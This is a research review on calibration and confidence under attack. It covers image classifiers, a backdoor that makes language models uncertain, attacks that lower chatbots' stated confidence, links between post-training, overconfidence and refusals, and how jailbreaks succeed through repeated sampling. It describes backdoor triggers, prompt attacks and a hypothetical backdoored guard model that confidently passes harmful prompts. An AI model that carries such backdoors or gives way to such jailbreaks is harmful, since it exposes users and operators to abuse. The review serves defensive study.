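Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but not on attacked ones. Obadinma and colleagues designed a defense that trains models on calibration attacks, but it helped less than ordinary adversarial training.

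The two most effective defences for the ResNet-50 have important weaknesses. One slightly alters the output scores so that an attacker who follows them searches in the wrong direction. This deliberate gradient masking may not stop an attacker who has the model's weights or builds the attack on another model.

Obadinma and colleagues also propose compression scaling, which moves all confidences into the top three or four of 15 equal ranges, so none is below about 73%. Average confidence then stays close to accuracy as long as the model is usually right. But the method is meant to roughly preserve the order of predictions by confidence, and a maximum miscalibration attack tends to give errors higher confidence than right answers. A filter that rejects the least confident predictions would therefore still discard mostly right answers, even though the ECE has fallen by almost two thirds.

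### A worst case for the Brier score

Testing particular attacks can't show how much damage other attacks could do. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate limits on the miscalibration an attack can cause, which they call certified calibration. They start with Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies the copies and averages the results. For each image it can certify, the method guarantees that no change smaller than a radius R alters the label or moves the confidence outside a known range, from l to u. Because the method relies on random samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

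Since the labels can't change, the worst case for the Brier score is simple. Every right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [ Σ (1 − l)² over right predictions + Σ u² over wrong predictions ]

Suppose a model classifies ten images, eight correctly with 85% confidence and two incorrectly with 60% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.09. If an attacker can lower confidence in the right answers to 70% and raise confidence in the wrong ones to 80%, the score can rise to (8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.20.

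No attack within the radius, known or unknown, can make the score worse than this bound. However, the guarantee covers only the tested images whose labels the method can certify at that radius. It also applies only to changes of limited total size, so it would not cover jailbreaks. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the worst-case score of lightly smoothed models roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. It rose by less than half for heavily smoothed models, but these did worse at small radii.

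### Why the ECE limit is only approximate

The same shortcut doesn't work for ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a group. Suppose an attacker can set a right prediction's confidence anywhere from 62 to 90% and a wrong one's anywhere from 40 to 68%. The worst Brier score comes from 62% for the right prediction and 68% for the wrong one. If the groups are 10 points wide, both predictions fall in the group from 60 to 70%, where average confidence is 65% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 15%. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to 59% puts it in a separate group and raises the ECE to 48.5%.

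Finding the worst ECE therefore means choosing a group and a confidence for every prediction together. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 20 points higher than a simpler search did. Unlike the Brier limit, which is a proven bound, their result is an estimate, and the true worst case could be higher.

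Adversarial calibration training is meant to lower these limits. It starts with an adversarially trained model and searches for image changes that maximise either the Brier score or the estimated worst ECE, instead of the usual loss. It then trains the model on the changed images with the usual loss. The table shows the estimated worst ECE on CIFAR-10 for models within 3 points of the best certified accuracy at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model provably labels correctly under any attack within the radius.

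| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Calibration training, Brier | Calibration training, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

Calibration training made little difference at small radii but lowered the estimated worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) by 8 to 9 points at larger ones. In one comparison at a radius of 0.5, it also raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1 to 2%. At a radius of 1.0, which corresponds to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 steps out of 255, even the best method leaves an estimated worst-case ECE of 47%.

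### Whether adversarial training also protects confidence

Ordinary adversarial training may give some of this protection without a special method. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained to resist label-changing attacks also give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under attack. The paper measures the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest predictive entropy that an attacker can produce by altering an input within a given limit.

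Their theory considers two classes, A and B. Suppose an image with a given appearance belongs to A with probability z, and an attack can shift the model's output by β towards the wrong class. If the model gives A a probability of α before the attack, its average loss under attack is

loss = −z × log(α − β) − (1 − z) × log(1 − α − β)

The loss is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model learns to give A a probability of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.9. The earlier one-dimensional example showed the same underconfidence on clean images. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training also narrows the uncertainty span. They tested adversarially trained models from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a model that labels every pixel of an image, and conclude that the experiments support the theory.

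However, a narrow span isn't enough to show that a model is secure. Dividing any model's scores by 1,000 would bring every prediction close to an even split, which would also narrow the span to almost nothing. An attacker could still change which predictions rank as most confident.

Adversarial training can protect a model's calibration against attack. Emde and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 per pixel, using a version of ECE in which every group has the same number of predictions. The most damaging of four attacks raised a standard ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, but raised an adversarially trained one's only from 9.0% to 13.5%. An attack that raised the adversarially trained model's confidence lowered its calibration error to 0.9%, which fits the theory that such models are underconfident on clean images.

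The protection was weaker on CIFAR-100, where Obadinma and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 still reached an ECE of 43%. They had kept its adversarial training light to preserve accuracy.

### Hidden triggers in language models

An attacker who can alter a model's training doesn't need to search for a new change to each input. They can instead train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is later activated by a trigger in the input. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that makes a language model uncertain about multiple-choice questions and is designed to leave its answers unchanged.

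They fine-tuned four models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B) on 2,000 questions with six options each. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and the training minimised the sum of two losses:

loss = λ × (distance from an even spread over the options, with the trigger) + (usual loss on the model's original answers)

The first term spreads the probability over all the options when the trigger is present, and the second keeps the original answer the most probable. In the paper's illustration, a model gives the right answer a probability of 93% without the trigger and 27% with it, still slightly higher than that of any other option. The trigger could be a short inserted string, a small change in phrasing or a change in writing style.

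With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three of the models and 97.2% for Yi-34B. An attack counted as successful if uncertainty was higher with the string than without it, so these rates don't show how much uncertainty rose. Some answers changed too. Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2% with the string present, and Mistral-7B's also fell. Llama-3-8B's rose slightly, from 62.6% to 64.2%, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that individual answers stayed the same.

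Zeng and colleagues' backdoor would make a system refuse or escalate questions it could have answered. A backdoor that made a guard model confident in a wrong verdict of "safe" would be more useful for getting harmful prompts through. The same kind of training could aim for a confident distribution instead of an even one, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test that in these experiments.

### Attacks on stated confidence

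Many commercial chatbots don't reveal their probabilities, so users and developers ask them to state their confidence in words or numbers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests whether an attacker can lower this stated confidence without changing a question's meaning. The test questions include medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The main experiments were on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

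One group of attacks changes the question, for example by replacing words or adding typing errors, and keeps the changes that lower the model's stated confidence. An attack that substituted, swapped and removed words lowered average confidence by 7.6 points overall, and by 17.6 points on the 42.5% of questions it affected. The effect was much greater when the model had to state a confidence for each step of its reasoning. GPT-3.5's average confidence on the multi-step questions then fell from 85.5% to 66.9%. The same attack also lowered average confidence in larger models, by 4.8 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Llama-3-70B.

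These attacks often changed the model's answers as well as its confidence. The same attack changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. A drop in confidence may therefore occur partly because the damaged question is harder to answer.

Another method adds an optimised sequence of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, so a single sequence can affect every later question. The strongest version lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by an average of 10.3 points, and by 29.5 points in the worst case, but lowered GPT-3.5's by only 1.6. A more natural-sounding version lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 6.7 points and changed 6.5% of its right answers. Random words about uncertainty changed almost as many right answers (5.9%) but lowered confidence by only 0.8 points, so the natural-sounding version comes closer to affecting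 confidence alone.

Most of the defences failed, and some did more harm than the attack. Obadinma and Zhu tested four on Llama-3-8B against the natural-sounding version:

- **Paraphrasing** rewrites the prompt before the model sees it. In one test on the medical questions, average confidence after paraphrasing an attacked prompt was 34.5 points below its original level. The attack alone never lowered this model's average confidence by more than 13.6 points. Paraphrasing also distorted harmless prompts, raising average confidence by 24.8 points in one test on the multi-step questions.
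- **SmoothLLM**, which makes random changes to the prompt, altered the stated confidence on most harmless prompts and did little to reduce the attack's effect.
- **Two filters**, one of which looks for improbable text, missed most of the successful attacks in most tests.

When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions, starting with the most important, average verbal confidence changed by less than 15 points even after most of the text was gone. The answers changed far more often. Confidence that hardly depends on the question is difficult to manipulate by editing the question, but it is also a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. Direct instructions to be more or less confident did cause very large shifts.

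### What clean calibration predicts

Calibration on clean data is a poor guide to calibration under attack. Obadinma and colleagues tested nine defences and recalibration methods on a ResNet-50 with each of three image datasets. The rank correlation between the methods' expected calibration error (ECE) on clean data and their ECE under attack was −0.47 on CIFAR-100, −0.05 on a set of object photographs and 0.06 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the method with the best clean calibration had the worst calibration under attack. Nine methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the results show no consistent benefit from better clean calibration.

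Expected calibration error (ECE) on unaltered inputs doesn't measure how much a model's confidence changes when someone alters the input. Backdoors are the extreme case, since a backdoored model can be perfectly calibrated on every test that doesn't include the backdoor's trigger.

Resistance to confidence attacks isn't enough for security either. A model that reports 90% confidence for every input can't be manipulated this way, but its confidence can't help a filter find errors. A developer who wants to use confidence as a defence therefore has to test it against both attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it, and check whether wrong answers still get lower confidence than right ones.

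## Whether training models to refuse makes them overconfident

The best argument that better calibration could make a chatbot easier to jailbreak is that it might undo some of the training that taught the chatbot to refuse. After a language model first learns to predict text, its confidence often matches its accuracy quite well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This post-training tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer replies, which can make it overconfident. If the same concentration also keeps its refusals firm, undoing it would both restore calibration and weaken refusals.

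There is good evidence that post-training often harms calibration. There is much less evidence that restoring calibration weakens refusals, because the most relevant studies either improve calibration without counting jailbreaks or change refusals without measuring calibration.

### How training with rewards sharpens a model

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more probable. The objective usually includes a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point:

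objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, use the known solution to this problem:

P_trained(reply | prompt) = P_reference(reply | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

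Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two possible replies, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

trained odds = reference odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 30% of the time before training, and a refusal earns 2 points more reward than compliance. The odds of refusal start at 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(4), or about 55, and the probability of refusal becomes 0.96. With β = 1, training multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probability becomes 0.76.

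The same formula can make a model overconfident about facts. Suppose the reference model gives its preferred answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it is calibrated. If those answers earn 1 point more reward than the alternatives, training raises the model's confidence in them but not its accuracy:

| Penalty strength | Probability of refusing | Confidence in the answer | Accuracy of the answer |
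|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.96 | 92% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 0.76 | 80% | 60% |
| β = 2 | 0.54 | 71% | 60% |
| Before training | 0.30 | 60% | 60% |

Raising β from 0.5 to 1 makes the answers better calibrated. It also raises the share of replies that comply with the harmful request from 4% to 24%, which helps an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Moving back towards the reference model can change the top-ranked output, which temperature scaling never does. In this example, compliance becomes more probable than refusal once β exceeds about 2.4, because the reference model gave compliance a higher probability than refusal.

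The formula describes training that has reached its exact optimum, which real training may not do. It has also become common practice to leave out the penalty, according to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), which omits it from its own experiments. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how current models behave.

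### How much calibration models lose

Early results were mixed. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) tested open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Expected calibration error (ECE) sometimes fell after post-training, for example for Llama-3-8B on humanities questions. But calibration got worse for every model on every task when Oh and Hwang read confidence from the letter of each option and used a stricter measure that also checks the probabilities of the options the model did not choose.

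Later measurements show a much larger effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven Gemma and Qwen models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. The models' ECEs were between 2 and 7% before post-training and between 33 and 66% afterwards, while their accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. On another set of hard science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

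*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 70% of the time, but training can make the model favour it almost always. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

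However, some kinds of post-training improve calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, started with 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 17.3% on a moderation dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on correct labels, raised its accuracy to 88.1% and cut its ECE to 3.9%. Reinforcement learning produced a similar accuracy of 88.8% but reduced the ECE only to 10.7%.

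Recent commercial models also differ widely in the confidence they state in words. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence and was clearly more confident when it was right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25%, the level for not knowing, or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers. A model can therefore still state useful confidence levels after extensive post-training.

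### Blending a model with its earlier version

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the lost calibration by merging each post-trained model with its earlier version. In the simplest form of merging, each weight in the new model is an average:

merged weight = λ × (post-trained weight) + (1 − λ) × (earlier weight)

Their main results use a version that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. Merging needs no further training, and a developer can choose any λ between 0 and 1. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B:

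| Share of post-trained model (λ) | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Instruction following | ToxiGen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 53.3% | 39.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend of the two models was more accurate than either one and had half the post-trained model's calibration error, but it followed instructions much less reliably.

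The experiment does not directly test whether restoring calibration weakens refusals, because Hu and colleagues did not measure refusals or jailbreaks. They warn that merging could weaken a model's safeguards, and they tested for this with two benchmarks, ToxiGen and WMDP. The Gemma scores on WMDP stayed between 56 and 59% at every blend, but WMDP measures hazardous knowledge rather than whether a model refuses to share it, so it wouldn't detect a loss of refusals.

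ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful statements, seems to test whether a model can detect toxicity, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of the toxicity of generated text. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists it as a test of toxicity detection and measures harmful replies separately, with 520 adversarial prompts. The scores also look more like detection scores. Gemma's score was almost exactly 43.2 for every blend from 0 to 50%, as one would expect if the model gave every statement the same verdict.

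Even if ToxiGen is a rough measure of safety, its scores don't closely track calibration. Blending in 10% of the earlier model removed about two thirds of the ToxiGen gain from post-training, but only a fifth of the calibration error that post-training added. Going from an even blend to the earlier model alone cut calibration error by another 24 points and left the ToxiGen score unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also argue that any blend must be at least as safe as the earlier model, which is already public. Their results don't fully support this, since every Qwen blend they tested scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the earlier Qwen model. Averaging two models' weights doesn't guarantee that the blend's behaviour will fall between theirs.

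### Better calibration from jailbreak research

Biéchy and colleagues tried to move models back towards their behaviour before post-training by changing only the prompt. They reworded harmless questions in ways that researchers had developed to get past refusals. If these rewordings counteract post-training in general, they should also bring back some of the uncertainty it removed.

They tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model answered every question ten times, and its confidence was the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer. The comparison was with simply asking the original question ten times. The best of three kinds of rewording cut the ECE by 15.8% on average, which is a relative reduction and amounts to 6.8 percentage points:

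| Model | Guessing an author's gender | Graduate-level questions | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34% → 23% | 39% → 25% | 73% → 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26% → 24% | 33% → 25% | 72% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 30% → 25% | 33% → 30% | 80% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% → 30% | 23% → 20% | 57% → 56% |

The ECE fell in all 12 cases, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. None of the improvements on GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, was significant with this rewording, but another kind of rewording significantly reduced its ECE on one of the three datasets. The models remained badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

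The paper includes a theorem about why such a method could work. It makes four assumptions:

- The trained model follows the reward formula exactly.
- The model is overconfident at every level of confidence.
- Training was aggressive, meaning that β is small compared with the differences in reward. The model's most probable answer then comes from reasoning with above-average reward.
- The rewording has exactly the same effect as a higher β, and the increase is small enough to leave the most probable answer unchanged and the model still overconfident.

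Under these assumptions, the rewording lowers the ECE if the model answers infinitely many times. The proof is short. For an overconfident model,

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

The accuracy stays the same because the most probable answer does. The confidence falls because the probability p of that answer changes with β at the rate

(p / β²) × (average reward of all replies − average reward of replies with that answer)

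The term in brackets is negative, so p falls as β rises, and the ECE falls with it.

With a finite number of answers K, the theorem allows an error proportional to √(log(number of options) / K). For four options and ten answers, this expression is about 0.37, much larger than the average measured improvement of 0.068, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that improvement.

It is also unclear whether the rewordings act like a higher β. Biéchy and colleagues found that the answers and the reasoning became more varied, as the theory predicts, but they call this evidence indirect. Any disturbance could make answers more varied. To test for this, they used easy mathematics problems on which the models were about 95% accurate and justifiably confident. Random noise made the results on these problems worse, but the rewordings did not make them significantly worse, so the added variety seems to depend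 at least partly on how hard the question is.

The theorem's last assumption is important for jailbreaks. If a refusal is the most probable reply and remains so after a small rise in β, a model that always gives its most probable reply still refuses. A successful jailbreak of such a model has to change the most probable reply, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The experiment also tests the argument in reverse. It shows that some techniques from jailbreak research can improve calibration on harmless questions, but not that improving calibration makes a model comply with harmful ones. Biéchy and colleagues suggest that stronger jailbreaks may improve calibration more, because their weakest rewording, a simplified version of a known attack, cut the ECE by only 2.9%. But they compared only three kinds of rewording and did not measure how well any of them worked as a jailbreak on these models.

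### Unsafe replies that resemble the earlier model

If refusals depend on how far training has moved a model from its starting point, unsafe replies should look more like the model's replies before that training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found this pattern in models trained to reason about safety. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model writes out why it should refuse or answer each prompt, and a smaller model learns to imitate that reasoning.

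Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that produced an unsafe reply on one try produced safe replies more than half the time. The unsafe replies tended to leave the model's internal activity closer to that of the same model before safety training. Choosing the reply whose internal activity was least similar to the earlier model's reduced the attack success rate by 28 to 35% on average across three benchmarks, compared with taking a single reply.

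This supports the idea that unsafe behaviour from before the safety training survives it. However, the earlier models had already had ordinary instruction tuning, so these replies don't show a return to a model that had never learned to refuse. When Pathmanathan and Huang tried the same method on models with only ordinary instruction tuning, it changed attack success by less than 3%. They conclude that the pattern may be specific to training on another model's reasoning.

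Their results also contradict the simple view that high confidence keeps a model refusing. When the model gave several replies to the same harmful prompt, choosing the one with the highest self-certainty (a measure of how concentrated the model's word probabilities are) raised attack success by 46, 76 and 87% on the three benchmarks.

Safety training made the models harder to attack. A program that repeatedly revised its jailbreaks succeeded on 68% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B before deliberative alignment and 18% afterwards. For a much smaller Llama model, the rate fell from 88% to 68%. Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure how well calibrated the models' answers were, so it is unknown whether the models also became more overconfident.

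### A shared cause is not a causal link

If post-training causes both overconfidence and refusals, reversing it would affect both, but correcting the overconfidence alone might not affect refusals. For example, temperature scaling applied only to the confidence reported for multiple-choice answers doesn't change the model's refusals.

Methods that change a model's weights carry more risk, because the same parts of the model may serve both purposes. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, provide the closest evidence, although they studied truthfulness rather than calibration. They found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity that is associated with false answers, and steered the model away from it:

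| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, and the other two benchmarks contain harmful requests. Mild steering had little effect on accuracy or refusals. Strong steering made the model more truthful, but the model also complied with most of the harmful requests.

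Mahmoud and colleagues traced the trade-off to attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals, and steering weakened both contributions. The researchers then developed a fine-tuning method that leaves the directions associated with refusal unchanged, and report that it largely avoided the trade-off, preserving refusals without making the model less truthful.

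A calibration method could have a similar side effect if it changed the same heads. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure confidence, and a model can become more truthful without becoming better calibrated. Their experiment is a reason to check refusals after any such change, but it isn't evidence that calibration weakens them.

### Confidence in answers and confidence in refusing

The argument also conflates a model's confidence in its answers with its confidence in refusing. In the earlier example, training made the model overconfident in an answer that was right only 60% of the time. For a clearly harmful request, however, refusing is always right. A model that refuses such a request with probability 0.96 is slightly underconfident, so lowering the probability to 0.76 makes its calibration worse. A method that calibrated both decisions would lower the model's confidence in doubtful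 answers and raise its probability of refusing clearly harmful requests.

Measurements of the two kinds of confidence can also give very different results for the same model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then sent the same request in a new conversation. The test used 300 requests on sensitive topics, with two paraphrases of each. The ECE was 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 9.5% for GPT-5.2 and 21.6% for Llama 3.1 405B.

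By contrast, *RefusalBench* (2025) found an ECE of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it had to answer questions from documents or decline if the documents did not support an answer. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they show that a model's calibration on one task can be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

Neither test measures how hard a model is to jailbreak. Gondil counted a prediction as right if it matched what the model then did, not what it should have done. A model would have perfect calibration on this test if it complied with every harmful request and confidently predicted that it would.

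Gondil also reports that models seemed to refuse a request either nearly always or hardly ever, and refused almost none between 40 and 60% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that training has made refusals more all-or-nothing, because with three wordings per request, a refusal rate will usually be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so few requests could have fallen in that range.

### Training a model to be calibrated

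Some researchers train language models for calibration, which is closer to the intervention the argument is about. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned post-trained models on questions from particular subjects and reduced their ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. This shows that developers can correct the overconfidence without returning to the earlier model. However, the study measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, not refusals.

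Yaldiz and colleagues' method is more relevant to safety because they tested it on safe and unsafe prompts. It adds a second loss to reinforcement learning, applied only to the word that gives the model's verdict. This loss rewards full confidence when the verdict is right and pushes the probabilities towards an even split when it is wrong. On the moderation dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 10.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 7.1%, and accuracy stayed almost the same (88.5% against 88.8%). On a second set of prompts that the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 13.5% to 6.4% and accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.7%.

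Better calibration therefore didn't make the model noticeably worse at recognising unsafe prompts. But recognising an unsafe prompt is different from refusing it, and Yaldiz and colleagues did not test the models with jailbreaks.

Yaldiz and colleagues also found that a model can be extremely confident in a verdict that is easy to reverse. Before training, the models gave their final verdict more than 99% probability in nearly all samples. The researchers then replaced the reasoning before the verdict with reasoning from another example that supported the opposite verdict. On the moderation data, the verdict flipped in 92 to 100% of cases, and the model was usually just as confident in the new one. The high probability reflected only that the verdict followed from the reasoning, not that the reasoning was right or that the verdict would be hard to change. Lowering it would not necessarily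 make the model easier to mislead.

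## How uncertain refusals fail under repeated attempts

Training can make refusals more likely, but a chatbot that samples its replies may still occasionally comply with a request it usually refuses. A test with one reply per request will mostly miss this, but an attacker can send the same request repeatedly and needs only one useful reply.

If the model has a chance p of complying with each of k independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 2% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

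| Chance of compliance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Making compliance ten times rarer therefore means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may matter little if a program sends the requests.

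### Sampling a decision or applying a threshold

A system that refuses a harmful request with a calibrated probability of 98% will probably comply at least once in 50 attempts, because each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding. A system that applies a threshold to the same estimate will refuse all 50. It complies only if its estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, in which case it complies every time.

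In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call random systems' vulnerability to repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They compare a random classifier with a version that makes the same random choices every time. On average, both are equally accurate on a first attempt. If each had a 2% failure rate, it would fail on about two of 100 harmful requests at first. After 50 attempts at each request, the random version would have failed on about 64, while the fixed version would still have failed on about two.

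They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each image. As the attacker resubmitted the same images, accuracy fell with random noise but stayed the same with fixed noise. Fixing the noise can weaken the defence against attackers who optimise their images. For one of three defences, accuracy under such an attack was 67% with a single noise pattern and 88% with random noise, though rotating among three patterns removed the difference.

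A chatbot at a sampling temperature of 0 behaves much like the threshold system, because it always picks the most probable next word. But the comparison by Lucas and colleagues assumes the attacker resubmits an identical input. An attacker who rewords the request may find a version that the threshold system accepts.

### When the formula misleads

Requests differ in how likely they are to succeed, so putting their average p into the formula overstates the average success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose a model always refuses nine out of ten requests and complies with the tenth 20% of the time. After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with about 10% of them. With the average p of 2%, the formula gives 64%.

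*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in attempts to jailbreak several leading models with 159 harmful prompts. The formula described each prompt well, but the average success rate rose more slowly because some prompts had a very small chance of success and kept failing over many attempts. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt eventually succeeded against it, and the average success rate rose much faster.

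Attempts can also affect each other. Within one conversation, an earlier refusal remains in the text the model reads and could make the next refusal more or less likely. A service may also end the series by suspending an account after several suspicious requests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, measures fresh runs separately from what happens after an initial refusal. Adding fresh runs exposed more failures in every model, and many of them appeared within the first few runs.

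### How many requests eventually succeed

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. They took one reply to each request at a temperature of 0, then 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
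|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored 10,000 replies per request. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 on average, a model that never complied would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9%, so the judge's error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo's replies, but it may have been higher on the other models' replies.

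*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that the measured success of repeated attempts can depend heavily on how replies are judged. It collected 100 replies to each of 50 harmful requests. A check for refusal phrases found at least one apparent success for every request, and two other automated judges found one for 80% and 50% of requests. Manual inspection found a real success for about 42%.

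Collecting 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a faster method. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful reply the weight

weight = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)

If each harmful reply is 1,000 times more probable in the altered model than in the original, it counts as 0.001 of a harmful reply. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

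### Changes across random seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a refusal changes when only the sampling changes. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures. At each temperature it used five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. This produced 70,080 replies, which another language model labelled as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. The table shows the share that received more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature:

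| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changed decisions across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, perhaps because the replies became less coherent. A higher temperature can therefore make refusals less consistent without raising the average chance of compliance.

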